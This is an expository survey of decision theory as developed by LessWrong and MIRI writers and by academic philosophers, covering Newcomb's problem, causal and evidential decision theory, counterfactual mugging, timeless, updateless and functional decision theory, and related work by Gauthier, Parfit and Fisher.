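# Decision theory for AI agents in online communities and academic philosophy

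## Newcomb's problem, the two standard theories and what counts as transfer

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the act with the highest total. In most everyday choices, there is no reason to ask which probability the rule calls for. The question matters in a small family of puzzles where someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction, because different interpretations of the rule then give different answers.

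Academic philosophers have argued about these puzzles since 1969. Since about 2009, a second group has also worked on them, mostly outside universities: writers on LessWrong, a public forum, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-university institute in Berkeley. They wanted a theory of choice for artificial agents and developed several. It is hard to establish whether either group learned from the other, because people who start from the same puzzle may well reach the same conclusions without having read each other.

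### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

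The 99% comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which the MIRI researchers Yudkowsky and Soares set out their rival to both standard theories. Nozick was vaguer and asked his readers to imagine a being whose forecast they believe will "almost certainly" be correct.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, specifies that the predictor must be equally reliable about people who take one box and people who take both. High overall accuracy is not enough, because if 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time, yet her forecasts carry no information about anyone. Neal also requires that the agent have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast.

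There are two opposing arguments about which choice to make. Nozick restated both in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column that Gardner gave him to answer readers' letters. The first argument is that one should take only the opaque box, because someone who does so will almost certainly find the million there, while someone who takes both will almost certainly leave with $1,000. The second is that one should take both, because the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Decision theorists say that taking both *dominates* taking one, because it is better in every possible state of the world.

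Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford (2010) quote the remark and add that Newcomb, with whom Benford published several papers, would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's column with a solution, 89 chose one box and 37 chose both. The rest recommended cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

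### Two readings of "expected utility"

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that the agent does the act. Write U(o) for the value of outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability of o given act a. Then, summing over all possible outcomes,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. Only the probability changes:

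EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

The expression do(a), which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. One imagines reaching into the situation and setting the act to a. Whatever the act causes changes accordingly, and everything else stays as it was. Philosophers reached the same idea earlier and by other routes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. In 1972 Robert Stalnaker suggested, in a letter to David Lewis, using the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, then S would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion in print in 1978. Lewis's own version of 1981 takes an average over hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act:

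EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a).

The weights P(K) are the same for every act, which is what makes the formula causal. In Newcomb's problem all these versions agree.

The payoffs are these:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that value is proportional to money. Under EDT the probability that the box is full depends on the act in view, because the act is evidence about the forecast:

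One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for EDT's one-boxing, a slip; their own probabilities give $990,000.) Under CDT the act has no influence on the box, so the probability that it is full is some number p, the same for both acts:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000.

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

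Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is. A follower of CDT who can predict her own choice will expect to win little, but she will still take both boxes.

The two theories can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability q about either choice, EDT favours one box whenever q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or equivalently, whenever q exceeds 0.5005. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the general form of this threshold, and many of Gardner's correspondents had calculated the 0.5005 figure five years earlier.

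One-boxers argue that people who take only the opaque box end up richer than people who take both. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, compares one-boxers with business-class passengers, who are richer than the people in economy though nobody gets rich by flying business class. He also repeats an argument that goes back to Nozick. A friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well would advise taking both boxes, whatever she sees. The agent already knows this, so it would be odd to refuse the advice.

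EDT has a related problem: it can recommend paying to avoid free information. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless the agent pays $100,000. An agent who follows EDT pays. If she saw the contents, she would take both boxes whether the box was full or empty, and she now expects about $11,000 from doing so, compared with $890,000 from paying and then taking one box. Neal still finds no consensus after fifty-seven years of debate.

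### Three variants

In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006), the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put the million in the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees two full boxes takes both under CDT, and also under EDT, because the agent can already see the million and the choice is no longer evidence about it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory, the agent takes only the second box, so this case separates the online work from both standard theories.

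In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the agent plays against someone in a separate room who reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A follower of CDT defects because her choice has no effect on the copy's. A follower of EDT cooperates because her cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Lewis argued that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem, with the other prisoner's choice taking the place of the prediction. He would defect even if he were certain that both prisoners would make the same choice.

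In the smoking lesion problem, an inherited lesion makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. A follower of CDT who enjoys smoking will smoke, while a follower of EDT will abstain because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In a similar case, Schwarz assigns −10 to cancer and +1 to the pleasure of smoking, with an 80% probability of cancer given smoking and 20% given abstinence. Under EDT, the expected value is then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining.

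Here most people side with CDT. From the beginning, Nozick had used a case with the same structure against the evidential reading. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a fatal gene that also produces a taste for scholarship, and the son wonders whether to become a baseball player to make it more likely that he is the other man's child. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. They argue that the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, that the agent can feel whether she has this desire, and that once she has taken it into account, the act gives her no further evidence of the lesion. If so, EDT permits smoking. But the defence works only for agents who know their own desires and choose by them, and Lewis, among others, objected that a theory of rational choice should also serve agents who don't.

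Many people want to smoke in the smoking lesion problem and take one box in Newcomb's problem, but neither standard theory, on its usual reading, allows both. Gibbard and Harper argued that no rational agent could do both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not, and they built functional decision theory (FDT) on that difference.

### Why programs run into predictors

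Newcomb's predictor is hypothetical, but Neal argues that present technology could produce a moderately good one by exploiting statistical patterns in how people choose. Neal also argues that predicting a person near-perfectly would require simulating their thoughts, which is far beyond current technology.

Simulating a computer program is routine. Anyone who has the code can run a copy in advance on the same input and record the output. If the program is deterministic, the original will later produce the same output, just as two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Another program can also analyze the code to try to predict what it will do without running it. So a software agent may face copies of itself, and may deal with parties who already know what it will choose. Lewis described the principle in 1979, though he was not trying to build such an agent. He treated simulation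 as the model example of a predictive process, and allowed that the replica might be "a pattern of bits in a computer".

A programmer also acts earlier than the agent in the puzzle. She writes the decision rule before the predictor inspects it, so the rule is one of the causes of the forecast. CDT therefore gives a programmer who expects her agent to meet Newcomb's predictor good reason to write one that takes one box. Causal decision theorists can accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time but still irrational to one-box when the moment comes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this concession defeats CDT, because an agent that followed CDT and could rewrite its own code would stop using CDT for future encounters with predictors. Whether that counts against the theory depends on whether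 one is assessing a single act or the design of an agent, and people who build agents naturally assess the design.

Neal instead argues that if a simulated person has the same experiences as the real one, an agent deliberating about the boxes cannot tell which of the two she is. Her choice may be what causes the predictor to fill the box, in which case CDT recommends taking only one box. The argument assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which the right computation is enough for a mind. Those who accept it can explain one-boxing without a new decision theory.

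### Two groups and four relations

Philosophers publish in journals, edited collections and books from university presses. A journal's editor normally sends a submission to referees, specialists who advise whether to publish it and what the author must change first. Important work has never appeared only in refereed journals. Nozick's paper came out in a volume honouring the philosopher Carl Hempel, and a magazine column made the puzzle famous.

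On LessWrong, authors post first, and readers then check the work in comments and votes. MIRI's researchers also release technical reports and preprints, which don't need a referee's approval, and have sometimes submitted papers to journals. The online writers knew they were arguing against academic decision theorists. *Causal decision theories*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a sister site of LessWrong), describes CDT as the dominant academic theory as of 2016 and presents "logical decision theory", a collective name for the online theories, as the newer alternative.

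Transfer means that one group used a result because it had learned of the result from the other. A result can relate to the two bodies of work in one of four ways.

*Independent discovery* means that each group reached the result without getting it from the other. Small examples are easy to find. Arbital's online explainer *Newcomb's Problem* stipulates that the predictor, Omega, never plays twice with the same person. Neal imposes the same condition so that concern for future rounds doesn't affect the decision. Anyone who thinks carefully about the puzzle will want that rule, so the match is no evidence that Neal took it from the website.

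*Import from academia* means that the online group took a result from the philosophers or other university researchers. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares say they borrow a theorem from the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility.

*Export to academia* is transfer in the opposite direction. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026), written at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, lists XOR blackmail among the field's well-known problems and cites a 2020 article by Levinstein and Soares. XOR blackmail is a puzzle about extortion by a predictor that also appears in MIRI's papers.

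That article is itself *joint work*, the relation in which members of both groups produce a result together, because Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher and Soares was at MIRI. An idea can therefore pass through more than one relation, and the final citation shows only the last step.

Citations can also mislead because some record a similarity rather than an influence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce influenced them, but in the sentence before, they call the ideas of six authors, including philosophers, "reminiscent" of FDT. That description would fit even if they had found the earlier work only after finishing their own. Publication dates can show that an earlier paper didn't borrow from a later one, but not that the later author read the earlier paper. Where both groups had read Nozick and Lewis, a similarity between their ideas may come from that shared reading, much as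 smoking and cancer go together in the lesion case because the lesion causes both.

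## How the online theories were built, from forum posts to functional decision theory

Forum posts are dated, so the order in which the online theories appeared is easy to reconstruct. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, which Issa Rice began, lists most of the steps. The dates show who published an idea first, but not who influenced whom or how long an author had held an idea before publishing it. Forum posts sometimes contain other evidence of this, such as a link to an earlier post or an author's own account of where an idea came from.

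### Before LessWrong

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, was working on related questions ten years before LessWrong opened. On 21 January 1999 he posted a proposal, later known as UDASSA, to everything-list, a mailing list about theories on which all possible universes exist. It concerned anthropic reasoning, the study of what an observer should believe when there may be many observers like her and she can't tell which one she is. In a mailing-list discussion in July 2002, Hal Finney raised ideas that Dai later judged "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT", meaning timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up in 2010. In March 2006 Dai sent everything-list a message he later called "a 2006 proto-UDT", an early form of his own updateless decision theory.

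Dai drew these connections when he already knew the finished theories, so they are not evidence that Yudkowsky had read Finney.

MIT Press published Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, the source of the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in May 2006. By August 2009, Drescher was exchanging ideas directly with LessWrong's writers. On 20 August, he proposed his own theory, metacircular decision theory, in a comment on a post about the ingredients of TDT.

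### Counterfactual mugging

On 19 March 2009, about a month after LessWrong opened, Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, the problem that did most to separate the new theories from the old ones. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She had never heard of the game before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

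Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit at all. If the agent had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 should she refuse, and the contract would have been well worth signing. Nesov left her no chance to do so. He also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so that she can't justify paying by the gains of her counterparts in other branches.

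She refuses to pay under both standard theories. Under CDT, paying would cause nothing good. Under EDT, given that the coin came up tails, paying is evidence only that she is $100 poorer. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory classes this as dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent who could commit in advance would choose differently than she does when the moment comes.

CDT and EDT differ on how late an agent can still commit to paying. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running the copy. A follower of CDT will commit to paying if asked before the scan, because her commitment then affects the copy. If asked after the scan, she refuses, even if she doesn't yet know how the coin fell. A follower of EDT who regards her choice as correlated with the copy's will agree to pay until she learns that the coin came up tails. The entry adds an exception: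 an agent who thinks she might be the simulated copy can have reason to pay under either theory. Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem relies on the same idea.

Nesov's readers looked for ways to reverse the verdict, and one imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would not have paid Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. The usual reply is that Nesov's problem stipulates Omega, and nobody has reason to think No-mega equally likely once Omega has turned up. This reply relies on what the agent has learned, and another reader objected that if she may use her knowledge that Omega is real, she should also be able to use her knowledge that the coin came up tails, in which case she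 should keep her money. Anyone who defends paying has to say which earlier state of belief the agent should choose from, and why.

Nesov may not have been the first to think of counterfactual mugging. On 30 May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about his discussions with Joshua Von Korff, who had devised a procedure that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. In June 2013, four years after Nesov's post, a commenter there wrote that Von Korff had come up with counterfactual mugging too. The delay suggests, if anything, that the forum had worked without knowing of him. As Timelines Wiki notes, Easwaran's post doesn't make clear when Von Korff had his ideas or whether he ever wrote them up.

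### Timeless decision theory

By the summer of 2009, LessWrong's writers were regularly discussing TDT, although Yudkowsky had not yet published it. One reader pointed this out and asked the people using the name what they thought it referred to.

TDT was meant to let an agent both take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which neither standard theory allows. A TDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the computation she runs. Yudkowsky kept the causal theorist's diagram of what influences what and added a node for the result of that computation. In Newcomb's problem, both the agent's act and the prediction depend on this node, so when she imagines a different value for it, she imagines both changing. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't depend on the node, so she smokes.

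Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, published in 2010 by the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), argues that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ even by causal standards. A follower of CDT would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the predictor had studied her, because it would make the million more likely. She would reject a binding commitment to give up smoking, offered before any cancer had spread, because it would do nothing for her health. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat this argument.

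Counterfactual mugging exposed a gap in TDT. An agent who knows the coin came up tails assigns heads a probability of zero, so setting her computation's output to "pay" only loses her $100. She can conclude that she should pay if her diagram still includes the heads branch, but TDT gives no rule for when to include a branch that she knows did not happen. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined. It adds that Yudkowsky defended paying if the offer recurs, but Nesov's version rules out repeat offers. On 20 July 2009 Yudkowsky published *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, which links to Nesov's post.

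### Updateless decision theory

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) appeared three and a half weeks later, on 13 August. Dai explained that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon, so he had combined ideas from the forum with a few of his own. This explanation is better evidence of influence than any date. Dai published a full theory first but built it partly on discussion of Yudkowsky's, which complicates the question of priority. The theory was later named "updateless decision theory" (UDT).

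Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that knows its own source code. S receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y, any other program that runs S, or different code logically equivalent to S, on X will also get Y. Dai then treats the physical world as another program that contains S, so choosing an output means choosing how the world-program will run.

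The agent may not know which program describes her world, so she works with a list of candidates. In 2011 McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set the procedure out as a formula. Write E for a combination of histories, one for each program on the list, and U(E) for its value to the agent. For each possible output Y, the agent computes

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

summing over all the combinations E, and returns the Y with the highest total. M is what Dai named the "mathematical intuition". It gives the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

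The theory is updateless in the sense that the agent never uses X to rule out any of the programs. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, which swaps heads and tails, the agent starts with $100. If she pays, she ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If she refuses, she ends with $100 either way. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, the same figure Nesov gave, and she pays because she still counts both outcomes after seeing the coin.

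Such an agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, a program draws balls without replacement from an urn with five red and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability of red, and her answers are scored by a logarithmic rule. She gets the best average score over all possible orders by stating the share of red among the remaining balls, as a Bayesian would. She can do this because her input includes the record of earlier draws, and she can give a different output for each record. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) offers a more intuitive picture, in which an agent who can't tell her situation from those of her copies treats herself as being all of them at once.

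Dai left two large problems open. One was M, because nobody knew how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not worked out. The other was how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai also made the next correction, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, posted on 18 February 2010 with the subtitle "Fixing a Bug in UDT1". In his example, an agent and her copy are labelled 1 and 2. Each learns her own number and must press button A or button B without talking to the other. They each win $10 if they press different buttons and nothing otherwise.

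Suppose that copy 1 follows the 2009 rule and thinks that copy 2 will press A with probability q. Pressing A is then worth (1 − q) × $10 to her, and pressing B is worth q × $10. If q is above one half, she presses B. But the numbers 1 and 2 are only labels, so copy 2 has the same reasons to hold the same belief about copy 1, and she presses B too. If q is below one half, they both press A. If q is exactly one half, the two buttons are worth the same, and a fixed rule such as "take the first in the alphabet" makes both copies press the same button. In all three cases they win nothing, even though each copy has made her best choice given her beliefs.

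The remedy is to choose a policy, a complete plan that says what to do after each possible observation. In this case there are four:

| Copy 1 presses | Copy 2 presses | Each copy wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

McAllister's formula for the corrected theory, UDT1.1, replaces the output Y with an input-output map f, which is a policy in mathematical form:

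EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The agent first finds the map f* with the highest total. She then looks at her input X and returns f*(X). Two maps tie for best here, but both copies do the same calculation with the same code, so they break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the map in the second row, copy 1 presses A, copy 2 presses B, and both win. Two agents with different code could break the tie differently and still fail.

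The 2009 rule can succeed in such cases, because it leaves M unspecified and a programmer could supply one that already assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2. But she would then have solved the coordination problem herself. LessWrong's entry gives a case where the result depends on what the agent believes beforehand. The agent sees how a coin lands and may ask for $10 or $20, but she gets nothing if she would have asked for a different sum had the coin landed the other way. If she chooses act by act, she asks for $20 only when she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that her other self would do the same, and otherwise asks for $10. An agent who compares policies always asks for $20.

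Because UDT chooses policies, it also conflicts with standard game theory. Suppose Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If he steals anyway, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off, so game theorists usually dismiss such threats as not credible. Under UDT, it can be rational for Alice to follow through if people like Bob seldom steal from people who carry out such threats, because she would then rarely have to do so.

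Work on UDT continued, but less of it was public, so an idea may be older than its first public post. In April 2010 Drescher raised the "agent simulates predictor" problem on a private mailing list for decision theory. An agent with enough computing power may be able to work out the predictor's forecast. If she then treats the forecast as settled, she takes both boxes, as the predictor will have expected. Vladimir Slepnev published the problem on LessWrong in May 2011. Dai proposed a revised theory, UDT2, on the same private list in 2011, but public descriptions followed only in September 2013 and January 2014.

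### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT as a preprint in October 2017. They claim to add to earlier ideas a single simple rule that outperforms both standard theories, and they don't present FDT as a repair of UDT. FDT keeps UDT's treatment of observations, which TDT lacked, but replaces UDT's unexplained mathematical intuition with the kind of diagram causal theorists already used.

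The diagram shows a relation called subjunctive dependence. Two processes that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function, even if neither causes the other. For example, the outputs of two calculators working on the same sum are linked in this way. A shared colour doesn't link them. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

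FDT's formula is easiest to read beside the one for CDT:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her diagram of dependence, x is what she has observed and V is the value of the outcome. E is expected value, and "argmax" picks the action a that makes it highest. The term FDT(P, G, x) inside the second formula is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of her own decision procedure. She doesn't need to know its value to reason about it.

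FDT differs from CDT in two ways. First, a follower of FDT imagines changing the output of the function that produces her act, along with everything else that depends on this output, instead of her physical act. Second, she uses what she has observed only to decide which variable to change, whereas a follower of CDT first conditions on it. In counterfactual mugging, a follower of FDT sets the output for "asked for $100 after tails" and still counts the heads outcome, so she pays.

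FDT recommends a different choice from both CDT and EDT in a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a follower of CDT sees that paying will bring her nothing, so she keeps the money. A follower of EDT also keeps it. She already knows that she has been rescued, and learning that she had paid would only be bad news. Both can foresee this while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure returned "pay" on reaching the city. The driver's judgement depends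 on the same procedure, so it changes too. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and non-payers, the two outputs compare as follows:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.

Refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000.

She pays, even though she is already in the city. To reach this answer, she has to imagine that if she refused, she would probably never have arrived, which contradicts what she can see. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is odd, but reply that followers of CDT also imagine impossible things, since they suppose that a predictor known to be perfect would be wrong just this once.

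They also point out that the problem has the same structure as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In both, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 afterward. They suspect that the framing explains why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, since a hitchhiker who doesn't pay seems to betray the person who saved her life.

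### Where the theories still differ

The online theories share the idea that an agent chooses the result of a computation, but differ over three things:

| Theory | What the agent chooses | Does she first condition on her observations? | How she works out the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | An output | Yes | Causal diagram with a node for her computation |
| UDT (2009) | An output for the input received | No | Unspecified "mathematical intuition" |
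| UDT1.1 (2010) | A policy | No | Unspecified "mathematical intuition" |
| FDT (2017 formula) | An output for the input received | No | Diagram of causal and logical dependence, supplied in advance |

As the last row shows, the FDT formula printed in 2017 selects one output for one observation, as UDT did before Dai corrected it in 2010, so it does not guarantee that the two copies will press different buttons. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies, but left it out to simplify the exposition because the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. A philosopher who knew FDT only from the formula would therefore not know the version they preferred.

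Dai and Yudkowsky also differ on the last column. Dai's approach is close to EDT because his agent asks what she should expect given that her program returns a certain output, whereas Yudkowsky's is close to CDT because his agent intervenes on a diagram to set the output. LessWrong's entry quotes Soares as recalling that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style diagrams and is holding out for a method that conditions on the output under uncertainty about logical facts. The evidential approach counts every correlation that the agent believes to hold between her output and the world, while the causal approach counts only those that the diagram marks as dependence.

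Neither side has a finished method. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT, but say that nobody has defined the conditional probabilities it needs, since an agent's program will only ever give one of the outputs she considers. Their own version needs an accurate diagram, and they think how to construct one is perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

### Dai's list of open problems

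Dai himself grew less confident. In Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, which he posted no later than January 2024, he wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. Where decision theory once had one major open problem, the choice between CDT and EDT, it now had a whole collection:

1. *Values that refer to oneself.* People care about what happens to *them*, here and now, and such values aren't stable under reflection. Before someone is copied, she may want both copies to fare equally well, but afterwards each may put herself first. UDT avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent has no values of this kind.
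2. *Commitment races.* In a conflict each side may gain by committing itself before it has worked out what the other will do. An agent can ignore her observations when she chooses a policy, but it isn't clear how she could also ignore the conclusions of her own reasoning.
3. *Anthropic reasoning.* UDT turns questions of what to believe here into questions of what to prefer. Dai asks whether this is correct and, if it is, where the preferences are supposed to come from.
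4. *Defectors in a cooperative population.* Followers of CDT can do better than followers of TDT or UDT when they are few and nobody can recognise them.
5. *Game theory.* Interactions between agents are generally harder to analyse under UDT than under CDT.
6. *Human beings.* UDT assumes an agent that can read its own source code. People can't, so it is unclear how they should reason about correlations between their decisions and other people's.
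7. *Logical conditionals and counterfactuals.* Nobody has settled how to define them, or shown that the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions.

The fourth problem challenges the claim that an agent who followed CDT would want to give it up. Members of a large population each play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a randomly chosen opponent, with the payoffs used earlier. Nearly all of them follow TDT or UDT, and they cooperate because their opponent probably reasons as they do. A typical cooperator wins $1,000,000. One of the few followers of CDT, who defects against the same population, typically wins $1,001,000. She has no reason to change her theory, so Dai asks what basis there is for calling UDT a clear advance.

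One commenter replied that this is just one example of the general advantage of having others wrongly believe that one's choice is tied to theirs. Another, who was developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, argued that progress on that theory had strengthened the case for the intuition behind UDT, though not for any of the old formal versions. Dai thought an approach at such an early stage was quite likely to get stuck, and he still considered most of his problems wide open.

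His post began by suggesting that MIRI may have attracted less interest from academic philosophers by presenting FDT as a clear advance than it would have by presenting the whole line of work as a source of new puzzles. In the comments he withdrew this criticism as probably unfair. He didn't think he had objected when MIRI sent him drafts, and UDT had at first looked like an advance to him too, since it seemed to solve Newcomb's problem, cooperation with a copy, counterfactual mugging and anthropic reasoning all at once. Anthropic reasoning had first set him thinking in this direction, and it is now third on his list of unsolved problems.

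## Similar theories in academic philosophy

Several ideas in UDT and FDT had counterparts in academic philosophy, some of them decades old when LessWrong opened. How much the theories overlap depends on what each one evaluates (an act, a disposition or a plan), which beliefs it uses, and how it treats a predictor's forecast. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is a useful test because followers of both CDT and EDT take both boxes.

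Gibbard and Harper described the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in their work on causal decision theory, before the book by Drescher to which Yudkowsky and Soares credit it. Meacham (2010) explains in *Binding and Its Consequences* that Gibbard and Harper used it against one-boxers who argue that their theory makes people rich, since followers of EDT also end up poor when both boxes are transparent.

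### Choosing a disposition

David Gauthier proposed *constrained maximization* in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to show that people who care only about their own ends still have reason to keep agreements. A straightforward maximizer judges each act separately, so she breaks an agreement whenever that pays. But Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning that others can partly see how they are disposed to act, so she will get few chances to make agreements. A constrained maximizer, in Stephen Darwall's summary, keeps any mutually beneficial agreement she can make in a Prisoner's Dilemma and otherwise does what is best for herself. MacIntosh notes in *Two Gauthiers?* that she keeps agreements only with people who share her disposition.

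The payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma show how much the disposition can be worth. Suppose that an agent meets a constrained maximizer who reads other people correctly 99% of the time and cooperates only with those she takes to be like herself. The agent can expect:

As a constrained maximizer: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

As a straightforward maximizer: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

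These are also EDT's figures for Newcomb's problem, because the partner who reads dispositions plays the same role as the predictor. Gauthier can reach them without EDT, because having the disposition causes the partner to cooperate. He also doesn't rely on reputation. In a series of games with a known end, a straightforward maximizer may cooperate early to encourage her partner, but only a constrained maximizer will cooperate in the last round.

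Gauthier then argues, more controversially, that if it is rational to adopt the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. According to MacIntosh in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier holds that the correct theory of rationality is the one that would best advance our aims if we obeyed it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT in much the same way when they point to how well its followers do.

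In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) rejects this step. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One becomes disposed to carry out threats and plans to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore threats, and she does. If he now threatens her anyway and demands a coconut, ignoring him will kill them both. Parfit accepts that acquiring the disposition may have been best, but denies that this makes acting on it rational.

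In Darwall's version, Gauthier's rule covers only agreements. A constrained maximizer pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem because they had a deal that benefited both. In the transparent Newcomb problem there is no agreement, so under the rule she maximizes and takes both boxes. Yet Gauthier's argument for adopting a disposition applies just as well to a disposition to leave the $1,000 behind.

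In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher says that Gauthier's formulation has important problems and offers a more general replacement. Fisher evaluates dispositions as of a "critical point", the last natural opportunity for the agent's dispositions to take shape before the choice. In Newcomb's problem, this point comes before anything in the story has happened, so a disposition to take one box leads the predictor to put in the million. The same reasoning favours taking one box in the transparent case. Fisher argues that his theory serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality better than CDT does. He doesn't think intuitions about cases can settle the dispute between the two theories.

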